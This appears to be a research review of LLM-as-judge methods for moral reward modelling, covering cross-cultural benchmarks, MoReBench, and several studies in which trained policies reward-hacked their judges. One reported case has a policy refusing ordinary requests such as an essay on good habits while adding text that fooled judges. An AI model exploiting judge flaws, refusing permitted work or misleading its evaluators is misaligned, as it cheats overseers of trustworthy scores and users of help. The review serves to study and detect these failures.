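### Comparisons across countries

Most of these studies used small groups of people, often from a few countries. International surveys offer a broader comparison. Mohammadi, Papadopoulou and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Cultural Variations in Moral Judgments with Large Language Models*, used the World Values Survey, in which people in 55 countries rated how justifiable 19 behaviours are, and a 2013 Pew survey of eight moral issues in 39 countries. They had language models estimate how acceptable each behaviour is in each country, then correlated the estimates with the national averages:

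| Model | World Values Survey | Pew |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| GPT-4o | 0.50 | 0.62 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.47 | 0.68 |
| Gemma (9 billion parameters) | 0.44 | 0.57 |
| Llama 3.3 (70 billion) | 0.04 | −0.04 |
| Llama 2 (70 billion) | −0.33 | −0.60 |

The OpenAI models gave a number directly, while the researchers calculated the other models' scores from the probabilities of phrases such as "always justifiable" and "never justifiable". The researchers warn against comparing the two kinds of score, so the table doesn't show that GPT-4o understands other cultures better than Llama does. All of these models are also well behind current ones.

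A model can achieve a high correlation with little cultural knowledge. The calculation pools every combination of country and behaviour, so a model that rates stealing as worse than divorce everywhere will score well, even if it captures no differences between countries. The results for individual countries are more informative, and no model did well in all of them.

The survey averages may contain an error too. The researchers replaced missing answers in the World Values Survey, including "don't know", with 0, although the scale runs from 1 to 10. If those zeros went into the averages, countries where many people gave no rating would look more disapproving than they are.

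In Coyne's terms, these prompts ask for evidence about communities. A model might accurately report that most people in a country disapprove of divorce, yet call divorce ethical when asked only whether it is. When the model is used as a judge, the second kind of answer becomes the reward unless the developer specifies whose standard to apply.

### Whether matching verdicts is enough

All the comparisons so far treat human verdicts or ratings as the target. In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2026) object that predicting people's moral verdicts is a different skill from moral reasoning. A system that perfectly predicted how people answer mathematics questions would reproduce their mistakes, such as the belief that division always makes numbers smaller. In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar likewise argue that testing whether a system matches human judgements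 may not assess the reasoning that real decisions need. According to UAB's account of Joshua May's work, a 2026 *Nature* paper he co-authored argues that current tests do not prove moral competence.

One could reply that only the judge's score has to be right, because training uses nothing else from the judge. The disagreement is then about whether a judge that matches people on the tested cases will also match them on new ones. The judge's reasoning matters to a developer mainly as evidence of whether it will.

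Kilov and colleagues found signs that success on familiar cases may not carry over to other cases. In their first experiment, six models and members of the public analysed 12 published dilemmas. The researchers picked the best human analysis of each dilemma, which made the comparison harder for the models. Another 590 people, rather than a model, then compared the analyses in pairs. No model did significantly worse than the public on any of five questions, including which analysis best identified the morally important features. GPT-4o had the largest advantage on that question, equivalent to winning about 58% of comparisons with the human analyses.

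The second experiment used new scenarios that mixed the important features with irrelevant details, and several models did significantly worse than people at finding those features. The models, which included GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, are now old, so current ones may do better. Short dilemmas are still a poor test of this skill, because they leave out most of the irrelevant details that a judge would meet in a long record of an agent's actions.

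### MoReBench and the case for a more favourable view

*MoReBench* (Chiu, Lee and colleagues, 2025) uses rubrics to assess reasoning rather than verdicts. Fifty-three specialists in moral philosophy wrote 23,018 criteria for 1,000 dilemmas and weighted each criterion from −3 (critically detrimental) to 3 (critically important). A second specialist reviewed every rubric.

The researchers checked that the rubrics did not favour one conclusion. Experts wrote good analyses that reached opposite conclusions on each of 30 dilemmas, and the two sets had similar average scores, 0.53 and 0.55.

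To validate the judge as well, the researchers had two experts independently decide whether models' answers to 100 dilemmas met the criteria. The experts' agreement had a kappa of 0.75. The researchers then compared 7,176 of these verdicts, each taken at random from one of the two experts, with those of various candidate judges. They scored each judge by F1, a measure of accuracy that counts both wrong passes and wrong fails, and reported its worst result across five subsets. GPT-5 scored 77.5 and OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b scored 76.3 at about an eightieth of the cost, so they used gpt-oss-120b. If the experts passed half of the criteria, their agreement would correspond to an F1 of about 87.5. The judges were probably less accurate than a second expert, though using each judge's worst result exaggerates the gap.

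On MoReBench, models' written reasoning satisfied on average 81.1% of the criteria about avoiding harmful advice, but only 47.9% of those about weighing considerations against one another. (These figures are averages of the paper's results for individual models; its text gives 77.5% and 41.5%.) In a dilemma about AI chess tutors, for instance, Gemini 2.5 Pro missed that relying on the tutor could weaken students' own thinking and hence their tournament results. Scores on popular tests of mathematics, coding and general reasoning did not predict MoReBench scores.

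Zhu and Lazar reanalysed the benchmark in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (June 2026) and reached a more favourable view of the models. Lazar had also co-written the two critiques by Kilov and Snoswell. Zhu and Lazar first argue that the original comparison was unfair because the philosophers listed considerations while the models wrote open-ended answers. When three frontier models wrote rubrics for 100 of the dilemmas, their rubrics included between 83.6% and 89.0% of what the human rubrics contained. The same models' open-ended answers had scored between 68 and 72.

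Much weaker models did almost as well at writing rubrics. Rubrics by Mistral 7B, a model from 2023, covered 85.7% of the content of the human rubrics, more than Gemini 2.5 Pro's did. Zhu and Lazar conclude that even small models can identify the relevant moral considerations. The overlap could also arise because a long list of general points will match most rubrics. Comparing each human rubric with a model's rubric for a different dilemma would help to distinguish these explanations.

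Second, Zhu and Lazar argue that the models also found considerations the philosophers had missed. On 100 dilemmas chosen to favour the philosophers, 5,748 points appeared only in the models' rubrics and 2,542 only in the philosophers'. Nearly half of the models' extra points concerned practical wisdom or framing, such as suggesting concrete steps. Points about consequences were split almost evenly, with 878 found only by the models and 917 only by the philosophers. Zhu and Lazar acknowledge that some of the extra points may not be moral considerations.

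The third argument concerns the human criteria. The people who wrote MoReBench's criteria were told to include only what most good answers would contain. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro flagged 44% of the criteria as breaking this rule, for example by combining several requirements, and rewrote them. The average score of 13 models then rose from 70.9 to 89.3.

Some of the low scores therefore came from demanding wording, but the rewritten rubrics may not measure reasoning any better, since easier criteria raise every model's score. The gap between the best and worst models shrank from 11.7 points to 7.6, and the four-billion-parameter Gemma 3 came within a point of GPT-5.4. The new rubrics would also need to pass the original test of distinguishing good expert analyses from poor ones.

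Zhu and Lazar say that without a human comparison, nobody can tell whether a score of 60% is good. The expert analyses in MoReBench provide a partial comparison. On the benchmark's scale from 0 to 1, the good analyses averaged only 0.53 to 0.55, lower than the open-ended answers of all 13 models. They covered just 30 dilemmas and were only about 500 words long, so longer analyses might have met more criteria. Still, these results suggest that a low score is weak evidence of poor reasoning.

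For a developer who uses such rubrics as a reward, how much the wording changes scores may matter more than who is right about moral competence. Rewriting the criteria raised scores by 18.4 points on average, more than the original gap between the best and worst of the 13 models. Zhu and Lazar limit their claim to structured dilemmas, noting that a model can write a good rubric and still fail in messier situations, where it has to work out for itself what matters.

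## Why a judge that agrees with people can still fail as a reward

A validation study tests a judge on a fixed set of answers, but during training the policy keeps writing new ones, and the algorithm makes high-scoring answers more common. If the judge overrates some kind of answer, this can lead to reward hacking, where the judge's scores rise while the answers get no better or get worse. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), Gao and colleagues showed that the gap between the reward and true quality grows predictably as optimisation gets stronger.

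A judge can also be a poor reward before the policy has changed, because training may depend on a different kind of agreement from the one a validation study reports.

### Good scores overall, poor choices between answers

Suppose people and a judge score two answers to each of two requests out of ten:

| Request | Answer | People | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help writing an apology | A | 8 | 9 |
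| Help writing an apology | B | 9 | 8 |
| Help getting into a neighbour's wifi | A | 2 | 3 |
| Help getting into a neighbour's wifi | B | 3 | 2 |

These invented scores have a correlation of 0.95 because people and the judge both rate the apologies far above the wifi answers. But for each request, the judge scores the worse answer higher. GRPO compares only answers to the same request, so it would reinforce the worse answer both times.

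Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, measured this problem in best-of-N selection, where a program collects several answers to a prompt and keeps the one the judge scores highest. GPT-5 gave scores from 0 to 100 to four answers for each of 5,000 prompts, and Landesberg compared these with reference scores supplied with the dataset. The overall correlation was 0.47, but it fell to 0.27 when Landesberg subtracted each prompt's average from both sets of scores.

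To find out how useful the judge's choices were, Landesberg calculated

recovery = (judge's picks − random picks) / (best possible picks − random picks),

where each term is the average reference score of the chosen answers. Recovery was 21.0%, so using the judge gave about a fifth of the improvement that perfect choices would have given. The judge picked the best answer 31.6% of the time, compared with about 25% for a random choice.

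Most of the overall correlation of 0.47 came from agreement about which prompts had better answers on average. Differences between prompts made up 74% of the variance in the judge's scores and 81% of the variance in the reference scores. The correlation within prompts was 0.27, so differences between answers to the same prompt contributed only √(0.26 × 0.19) × 0.27, or about 0.06, to the overall correlation. The other 0.41 came from differences between prompts, which GRPO removes when it subtracts the group mean.

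GPT-5 also used only about 20 different scores, and it tied the two answers in 67% of pairs. In Landesberg's example, four answers have true qualities of 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68. If the judge gives all four the same score, the program has to choose at random, and the quality of its choice averages 0.74 instead of 0.90. In GRPO, all four answers would get an advantage of zero.

Asking the judge to compare two answers directly reduced ties from 59.8% to 3.9% on 7,000 pairs and raised recovery from 21.1% to 61.2%. The improvement in recovery did not carry over to choosing among four answers. GPT-4.1-mini's recovery was 12.3% when it compared every pair and 26.2% when it scored each answer separately. GPT-5 also did worse with comparisons.

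Recovery depended heavily on the judge, ranging on 500 of the prompts from 18.6% with Llama 3.3 to 69.4% with GPT-5.2. The test answers also affected how good a judge looked. Adding deliberately bad answers raised GPT-5's overall correlation from 0.47 to 0.82, although GPT-5 was no better at telling similar answers apart. A small pilot came closest to the conditions of GRPO, with four answers from a single model to each of 24 prompts. The judge's overall correlation was 0.70, but recovery was 2.2%.

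Landesberg did not train any policies. Random mistakes partly cancel out in training, so a judge with low recovery might still train a policy, but more slowly. Any consistent bias would also have more influence relative to the weak signal.

### Answers the judge has not seen before

A judge can agree with human labels on its validation cases and still disagree with them on many others of the same kind. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a judging prompt that developers tuned on 15 cases until it matched the human labels for 80% of them. On the full set of 54 cases, it matched 51.9%. If the full set included the original 15, the judge matched about 16 of the other 39, or 41%.

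Training also moves the policy away from the answers used for validation. As the policy improves, it comes to resemble a newer, stronger model, and trained judges can be less accurate on answers from such models. In *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained judges on pairs of one right and one wrong answer to difficult maths questions. The answers came from older models that solved 17% to 26% of the questions. When the researchers tested the judges on pairs from newer models that solved 42% to 50%, accuracy fell by 0.9 to 6.2 points in all nine combinations of judge model and training method.

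Part of this drop could be because stronger models make mistakes that are harder to spot. But judges trained on the newer models' answers were 0.3 to 7.6 points more accurate on those answers, so outdated training data was at least partly responsible. Continuing to train an old judge on newer answers also helped, reducing the drop from 5.5 points to 2.9 for a judge built on Llama 3.1.

In 17 of 18 comparisons, judges were also less accurate on questions that were not in their training data, by up to 10.2 points. Singh and colleagues studied maths and factual knowledge, where each question has a correct answer. The accuracy of a prompted judge with no special training might change differently over time, and measuring that change for a moral judge requires new human judgements.

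### How training selects a judge's mistakes

Unfamiliar answers would do less harm if the policy wrote them at random. But training reinforces whatever scores well, including answers the judge wrongly accepts. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, showed this with school maths problems, where it is easy to count the truly correct answers. The judges saw each solution but not the correct result. The table shows how a policy with half a billion parameters did on 200 new problems before and after 150 steps of GRPO:

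| Judge | Answers the judge accepted | Answers that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters | 47% → 58% | 33% → 33% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 60% → 88% | 33% → 30% |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 57% → 91% | 33% → 25% |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 68% → 100% | 33% → 9% |
| OLMo 2, 1 billion | 62% → 100% | 33% → 2% |

The wrong solutions that the judges accepted were often fluent. In one solution by a larger policy, every step was right except the last, which wrongly added 5, 8 and 28 to get 31. When Wang rewarded this larger policy for correct answers instead, its accuracy rose by 5.4 points. The judges made the small policy worse, but they may not be why it failed to improve, since it showed no clear gain even when rewarded for correct answers.

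Judges that were better at separating right from wrong answers before training were fooled less (a rank correlation of −0.69 over 12 combinations of judge and policy). It is therefore worth measuring a judge's accuracy on the policy's own answers. But even the best judge accepted more answers after training, although the policy did not solve more problems.

For tasks without a correct answer, it is harder to tell a rising score from a real improvement. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, therefore gave a judge a bias of their own choosing. They describe a judge's score as

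score = true reward + bias + noise.

The researchers treated the judge's ordinary score as the true reward and added 0.5 whenever an answer had a chosen feature, such as praising itself or using certain words. In six of eight settings, the policy learned to collect the bonus while the ordinary score stalled or fell. On HealthBench, a test of medical advice, training without a bonus raised the policy's score from 42.8 to 47.4, while training with a bonus for self-praise lowered it to 36.1.

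The policies began exploiting the bonus between steps 68 and 478, so a short trial run could easily miss the exploitation. They began sooner when good answers already tended to contain the rewarded feature, probably because training reinforced the feature along with the good answers. A moral judge that slightly overrates expressions of sympathy might be vulnerable in the same way, since many good answers also express sympathy.

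It is possible to predict which flaw a policy will exploit first. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, calculated each flaw's exposure:

exposure = answers per step × share of answers with the flaw × share of those the judge accepts.

Suppose one flaw appears in 0.5% of the policy's answers, and the judge accepts 90% of those. Another flaw appears in 2% of answers, and the judge accepts 50% of those. With 256 answers per step, answers with the first flaw receive about 1.2 rewards per step and answers with the second receive about 2.6. The policy would probably exploit the second flaw first, although the judge is better at catching it.

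The researchers tested this on maths problems with 14 kinds of empty or formulaic answer that judges sometimes accept. In all 12 main runs where the policy exploited a flaw, the first flaw it exploited was the one with the highest exposure. In just six of those runs, it was also the flaw the judge accepted most often. However, the researchers had first taught the policy to produce these answers occasionally. Without that step, the policy almost never wrote them and exploited no flaws within 300 steps.

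In the study by Lyu and colleagues, policies exploited a judge with 97.9% accuracy in all three runs on hard problems, but exploited a judge with 93.3% accuracy in only one of three. This seems to contradict Wang's finding that better judges were fooled less deeply. The likely explanation is that Wang's judges accepted ordinary wrong solutions, which are common in any sample of the policy's answers, while the flaws in Lyu and colleagues' judges were so rare that they hardly affected measured accuracy.

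Exploitation occurred only on hard problems, where an answer that fools the judge is often the only one in its group to pass and so gets a large advantage. A moral judge that rejects nearly every answer to a difficult dilemma could create the same conditions.

### Judges that reason before scoring

Letting a judge reason first might seem a way to make it harder to fool. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, tested this at Meta and Yale. They used OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b as a reference judge, in place of people, and trained smaller Qwen3 judges on its scores for answers to general requests. Some judges gave a score immediately and others reasoned first. The researchers then trained three policies with these judges by GRPO and had the reference judge score the results. Agreement below is Krippendorff's alpha:

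| Judge used in training | Agreement with the reference judge | Result according to the reference judge |
|---|---|---|
| 14 billion parameters, no reasoning | 0.88 | Severe reward hacking |
| 14 billion, no reasoning, given rubrics | 0.90 | Reward hacking |
| 8 billion, reasoning, trained on scores only | 0.86 | Reward hacking |
| 4 billion, reasoning, also trained on the reference judge's reasoning | 0.86 | High scores |
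| 8 billion, reasoning, also trained on the reference judge's reasoning | 0.89 | High scores |

Agreement on the fixed test set did not predict which judges would work as rewards. The judge with the highest agreement led to reward hacking, and two judges with the same agreement, 0.86, had opposite results. Among judges that didn't reason, larger ones only delayed the hacking, and a KL penalty did not prevent it. Judges that reasoned briefly did worse than those that reasoned at length.

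The high scores in the last two rows were misleading. The researchers read more than 100 outputs from a Llama policy trained with the four-billion-parameter reasoning judge. The policy consistently refused ordinary requests, such as one for an essay on good habits, and added text that led the judge to treat the refusal as correct. The reference judge still gave these outputs high scores even after the researchers rewrote its instructions to warn against this pattern.

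GPT-4.1 also overrated this policy's outputs when it judged the creative-writing part of the Arena-Hard benchmark. It preferred them to those of Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time, which ranked an eight-billion-parameter model above Gemini 2.5. During training, the reference judge's scores had risen slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then climbed quickly, which could easily look like a breakthrough.

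In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) seem to reach the opposite conclusion about reasoning. They trained Qwen3 judges to predict which of two stories a larger Qwen judge would prefer, then used them to train policies to write fiction. Reasoning judges were more accurate at every size than judges that answered immediately. Yet in seven of eight matched settings, the policy trained with the immediate judge reached a higher peak rating from the larger judge. In another test, an earlier checkpoint of a reasoning judge, with 79.2% accuracy, trained a better policy than a later checkpoint with 82.3% accuracy.

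The two studies conflict less than they seem to. The reasoning judges in the fiction study learned only from verdicts, and the judges in the Meta and Yale study that trained without the reference judge's reasoning also led to reward hacking. In both studies, the more successful judges worked the same way as their reference judge, which reasoned before scoring in the Meta and Yale study and answered immediately in the fiction study. Some of their success may therefore come from weaknesses they shared with the reference judge.

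The fiction study gives some reason to suspect that a judge can agree with people and still fail as a reward. Its reference judge had matched Reddit users' votes on 79% of pairs of human-written stories. But in one setting, a policy that this judge rated highly began 94% of its stories with the same line. When Raychev and colleagues had a different Qwen judge compare stories from two of the settings, it preferred the story from the immediate-judge setting in only 42 of 80 cases, close to an even split.

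### Better arguments without better moral judgement

In the examples so far, judges gave high scores to poor answers. A judge can also reward a real quality that isn't the one the developer wanted. In *Consistency Is Not Validity*, researchers at Google DeepMind trained Gemma-4 4B to write better moral arguments, hoping this would improve its moral judgement.

The training used 156 dilemmas from four classic novels, including *Les Misérables*. A logic program had checked that no action could satisfy both conflicting duties. For each prompt, the model wrote eight arguments from an assigned ethical perspective and then compared every pair in both orders. The model being trained was also the judge, so the judge changed during training.

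The researchers validated the judge on 15,000 pairs of arguments that people had written and rated, showing it each pair in both orders. The judge gave no consistent preference for a third of the pairs, but for the rest it matched the human preference 78.5% of the time. This rose to 93.3% where people's preference was strongest and fell to 55.0% where people rated the two arguments almost equally. The researchers conclude that the judge rated arguments much as people did.

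They then tested the policy on moral questions it had not trained on:

| Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict changed when the options swapped places | 14.3% | 6.6% |
| Gave indirect advice | 25.5% | 6.2% |
| Sided with whoever told the story | 45.3% | 44.0% |
| Accepted the user's framing of a problem | 5.2% | 7.5% |
| Chose the correct moral of a fable | 56.5% | 53.4% |

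The policy became more decisive and less sensitive to the order of the options. But it took the narrator's side about as often as before, accepted users' assumptions more readily and understood fables slightly less well. Someone who tested only the consistency of its verdicts would have concluded that its moral judgement had improved.

The evidence that the model became easier to sway is modest. The model itself scored how often it accepted the user's framing. Scoring by a larger Gemma judge gave a far higher rate, 54.3% before training, but also showed an increase. The researchers trained each version of the policy only once, but two variants of the method showed the same split between consistency and judgement.

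The people in the validation study rated the quality of arguments, not whether their conclusions were right, so the judge's high agreement with them couldn't show that the reward would improve moral judgement. The reward favoured words such as "must" and "should" more than any other feature of style, and the policy used them more often. The judge may still have judged the arguments well, since a firm conclusion can make an argument better.

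The validation was also misleading about what the judge favoured. On arguments written by people, its overall preference matched its rating of their rhetoric most often. On the policy's arguments, its preference followed rhetoric least and depended mainly on how well an argument helped to settle the disagreement. After training, the judge was as accurate as before on pairs that both versions could decide, but the share of pairs it could not decide had grown from 33.5% to 47.3%.

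### Tests that would have caught these failures

Each failure calls for a different test:

| Failure | Test that would probably have revealed it |
|---|---|
| Poor choices between answers to one prompt | People rank several of the policy's answers to the same prompt |
| Lower accuracy on newer models' answers | The developer repeats validation with a stronger model's answers and with new questions |
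| A flaw the policy can exploit | The developer measures how often the policy produces the flaw and how often the judge accepts it |
| Outputs that mislead even the reference judge | People read high-scoring outputs from late in training |
| Better arguments without better judgement | The trained policy answers moral questions with independent human labels, including versions with a slanted framing |

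The first test of a judge can take place before training and should report ties and within-prompt correlation as well as overall agreement. Landesberg suggests that a judge choosing among four answers starts to be useful at a within-prompt correlation of about 0.4, but no one has established a similar threshold for GRPO.

Lyu and colleagues' check for exploitable flaws can also be run before training. It needed only 4,000 answers from the starting policy, about 5% of the number in one training run. But it covers only flaws that someone has thought to list, and it predicts only the first one the policy will exploit. In three of the six runs that started with two known flaws, the policy later switched to the other flaw, so a developer would have to repeat the check during training.

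No test on a fixed set of answers could have caught the misleading refusals at Meta and Yale, because the policy only learned to write them during training. Comparing the training judge with the reference judge on new outputs would have exposed the judges that didn't reason, but not the last two in the table, because the reference judge misjudged those outputs too. Anyone who read a handful of the outputs would have noticed that the policy was refusing to write ordinary essays.

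Wang could see the policy getting worse on maths problems because the correct answers were known. To detect this with a moral judge, people would have to rate new answers at intervals throughout training, including the ones the judge scores highest.

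## Making results depend less on one model

Paying people to rate answers throughout training would expose many of the failures described above, but it is expensive. Cheaper remedies exist, though each addresses only some of the reasons why two judges disagree:

| Remedy | Ability | Values | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask one judge repeatedly and average | No change | No change | Falls |
| Average a panel of different judges | Cancels mistakes the judges don't share | Blends their values and keeps any they share | Falls |
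| Write the reward as a formula | No judge can misread the case | The developer chooses them openly | None |
| Let ethical theories vote | No change | The developer weights them openly | No change |
| Correct the judge with human labels | Reduces consistent mistakes | Moves towards the labellers' values | No change, and a small sample adds error |

### Panels of judges

A panel averages the scores of several models. Suppose every judge's error has the same variance and every pair of errors has the same correlation ρ. The sum of n errors then contains n variances and n(n − 1) covariances, each equal to ρ times the variance. Dividing by n² shows that the average has

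(1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n

times the variance of one judge's error. Five judges with unrelated errors cut the variance to a fifth. If ρ is 0.6, they cut it only to 0.68, so they are worth about 1.5 independent judges. Even a thousand such judges would be worth less than 1.7.

The formula covers errors that vary from answer to answer. Averaging does not reduce a bias common to all the judges. If all five score white lies 0.6 too high, so does the panel. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) gives an example with twelve evaluators whose biases correlate at 0.9. Averaging reduces their bias only about as much as averaging 1.1 independent evaluators would. It reduces the noise to 0.29 times that of one evaluator, so the panel looks far more reliable than a single evaluator even though it is almost as biased.

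Models' errors correlate strongly in practice. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) gave 1,000 pairs of sentences to nine models from seven families and asked whether one sentence implied the other, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had labelled each pair, and Kohli counted a model's answer as an error if it differed from the majority's. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39, which makes the nine models about as informative as 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 pairs, whereas the expected number would have been less than one if their errors had been independent.

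The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time and the best single judge 71.8%. On two similar datasets, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points. But a developer needs human labels to identify the best judge. On the first dataset, the nine judges' average accuracy was about 67.5%, so the panel beat a randomly chosen judge by about 4.5 points on average. A panel can therefore make a result depend less on the choice of model, even if it is no more accurate than the best judge.

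Choosing judges from different developers gives only limited protection against shared errors. In Kohli's panel, errors correlated at about 0.44 within a family and 0.39 across families, and the three most correlated pairs all crossed families. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) used simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity to tell whether the model treats a claim as true. It found a larger difference in correlation, 0.36 within families against 0.26 across them. Yet pairs from the same family both accepted 9.8% of false claims, and pairs from different families 8.9%. With another type of classifier, the figures were 8.4% within families and 8.9% across them.

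The benefit is small because two judges often accept the same false claim by coincidence. If each accepts a share p of false claims, both accept a share

p² + ρ · p(1 − p).

If two models each accept 20% of false claims (p), lowering the correlation between their errors (ρ) from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces the share of false claims that both accept only from 9.8% to 8.2%. The gain would disappear if the second model, chosen from another family, accepted 26% of false claims instead of 20%.

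Correlations can be higher on other tasks. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found that the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini correlated at 0.77 on average, so the three together are equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models had more correlated errors, so upgrading every judge may make a panel less diverse.

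### When judges share a standard that people don't

These studies used questions with an accepted answer, so they mostly measured shared mistakes. Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge*, come closer to measuring shared values. They compared five models with three human raters on 1,182 answers in eight Indian languages. The table gives the average correlations:

| What they rated | Two models | Two people | A model and a person |
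|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the language was acceptable | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.21 |
| Whether the answer made things up | 0.35 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Whether the answer met the task's checkable requirements | 0.53 | 0.47 | 0.42 |

On the first two questions, which the researchers class as subjective, the models agreed with one another about as much as people did, but much less with people. Adding models to the panel would therefore move its scores towards the models' shared standard rather than the human one. On another dataset, training judges on human ratings mostly widened the spread of their scores, a change that GRPO would cancel.

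The judges' scores alone cannot reveal an error that all the judges share, as Afrin and Shihab (2026) prove in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*. Suppose white lies are really worth 0.6 less than a developer assumes, and every judge overrates them by 0.6 more than the developer assumes. The judges would give the same scores, and disagree with each other by the same amounts, as they would if the developer's assumptions were correct. Telling the two cases apart requires outside evidence, such as human ratings.

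Logic sometimes provides such evidence. Gorbett and colleagues pair each claim with its opposite, such as "61 is larger than 72" and "61 is smaller than 72". A judge that accepts both must be wrong about one. In their example, two judges both accept the false claim in 10 of 100 pairs, and in six of those 10 they both accept the true claim too. The check exposes these six errors but misses the four in which both judges are consistently wrong. With moral questions, it could expose judges that call the same act both acceptable and unacceptable, but not a value that they apply consistently.

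Training can exploit any error that remains after averaging. Afrin and Shihab show that if a program picks the answer with the highest average score from K answers, the panel overrates that answer by at most √(2v · ln K) on average, where v is the variance of the panel's error. (This assumes bell-shaped errors and ignores any bias that is the same for every answer.) Using five judges whose errors have a correlation of 0.6, instead of one judge, lowers this limit by only 18%. They also cite experiments by Eisenstein and colleagues in which combining reward models reduced reward hacking but did not remove the flaws that all the models shared.

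Models on a judging panel should score separately, because discussion can change their verdicts. *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* (2025) tested six models and found that copies of the same model gave more utilitarian verdicts after deliberating together than when judging alone.

### Moral rewards written as formulas

For some tasks a developer can do without a judge. Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2024), in *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, trained a two-billion-parameter Gemma model on the iterated prisoner's dilemma, with moral rewards that a program calculated from the players' moves. The utilitarian reward was the sum of both players' points:

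| Model's move | Opponent's move | Model's points | Utilitarian reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | Cooperate | 3 | 6 |
| Cooperate | Defect | 0 | 4 |
| Defect | Cooperate | 4 | 4 |
| Defect | Defect | 1 | 2 |

The deontological reward was a fixed penalty for defecting against an opponent who had cooperated in the previous round, and 0 for every other legal move.

The utilitarian and deontological rewards differ when an opponent has just defected. The utilitarian reward still favours cooperation, while the deontological one is 0 whether the model cooperates or defects. Anyone can see this from the formulas, whereas finding a similar difference between two prompted judges would take many test cases. The formulas also have no noise, and no company can update or retire them. Models trained on these rewards learned the intended strategies, and some of these strategies carried over to other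 simple games. The training could also make a model unlearn a selfish strategy.

The approach stops working when a program can't calculate the morally relevant facts. Tennant and colleagues acknowledge that someone has to specify the reward for each environment, and their method needs a table of payoffs. No payoff table gives the value of a neighbour's consent or of a truthful but hurtful answer. A developer who asked a language model to fill in the numbers would again depend on that model's judgement. Narrow rubric criteria like those in *QUBRIC* are a compromise because the judge mainly has to check facts.

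A formula also doesn't determine which moral theory is right. Two developers who choose different theories will train different agents, but their readers will know that the difference comes from the choice of theory.

### Voting between ethical theories

A developer who doesn't want to commit to one moral theory needs a way to combine several. Ecoffet and Lehman (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, give each theory a credence, the degree of belief that it is correct, with all credences summing to 1. If all the theories scored actions on the same scale, the reward could be the average score weighted by credence. But it isn't clear how much welfare should count as equal to one broken rule, and the choice of units can change the result.

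Take the user who needs the neighbour's wifi to call an ambulance, with a credence of 0.4 in a utilitarian theory and 0.6 in a deontological one. The scores are invented:

| Option | Utilitarian score | Deontological score | Weighted average | Variance voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use the wifi without asking | 10 | 0 | 4.0 | −0.47 |
| Ask the neighbour first | 8 | 0.9 | 3.7 | 0.54 |
| Stay off the network | 0 | 1 | 0.6 | −0.07 |

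Using the wifi without asking has the highest weighted average, but only because the utilitarian scores go up to 10 and the deontological ones up to 1. If the developer multiplied the deontological scores by ten, the deontological ranking of the actions would stay the same, but asking first would have the highest weighted average, at 8.6.

Ecoffet and Lehman therefore propose that a theory's influence should depend on its credence and not on its scale. Variance voting does this by subtracting each theory's average score from its scores and dividing the results by the theory's standard deviation before weighting them by credence. In the example, asking first wins regardless of the units the developer uses.

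They also tried Nash voting, which gives each theory an equal budget and trains a separate agent to spend it on votes for or against actions. This method can't choose an action that is no theory's favourite, so it would rule out asking first. It also gives a theory no extra influence when more is at stake for that theory. Variance voting has a different weakness, since adding an irrelevant option can change which of the others wins. Arrow's theorem, a classic result in voting theory, implies that any deterministic method will have some such flaw unless it lets one theory decide everything.

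Variance voting resembles the method of Ichihara and colleagues, who standardised the rewards before adding them. But Ecoffet and Lehman divide by a spread averaged over all the situations an agent meets, so a moral theory has more influence in situations where its ratings of the options differ more. Standardising within each group of answers would give a trivial difference as much weight as a serious one.

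Ecoffet and Lehman tested these methods only in simple grid worlds based on trolley problems. Voting doesn't make the scores more accurate, and someone still has to choose the credences, perhaps by surveying the people affected. The advantage of voting over a panel's average is that critics can see the credences and dispute them. In the average, a value gains weight whenever more of the chosen models share it, and nobody has to justify that weight.

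### Correcting a judge with human labels

A small set of human labels can show how biased a judge is. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, study a simple correction:

corrected average = judge's average on all answers − average of (judge's verdict − human verdict) on the labelled sample.

Suppose a model judge approves 70% of 10,000 answers. People check another 200 from the same source and approve 120. The judge approves 140 of these 200, wrongly passing 28 and wrongly failing 8, so it is 10 points too lenient and the corrected approval rate is 60%. The standard error of this rate is about 3.0 points, compared with 3.5 for the 200 human labels alone. Because the judge is wrong on 18% of the checked answers, its 10,000 verdicts improve precision only as much as about 75 extra human labels would.

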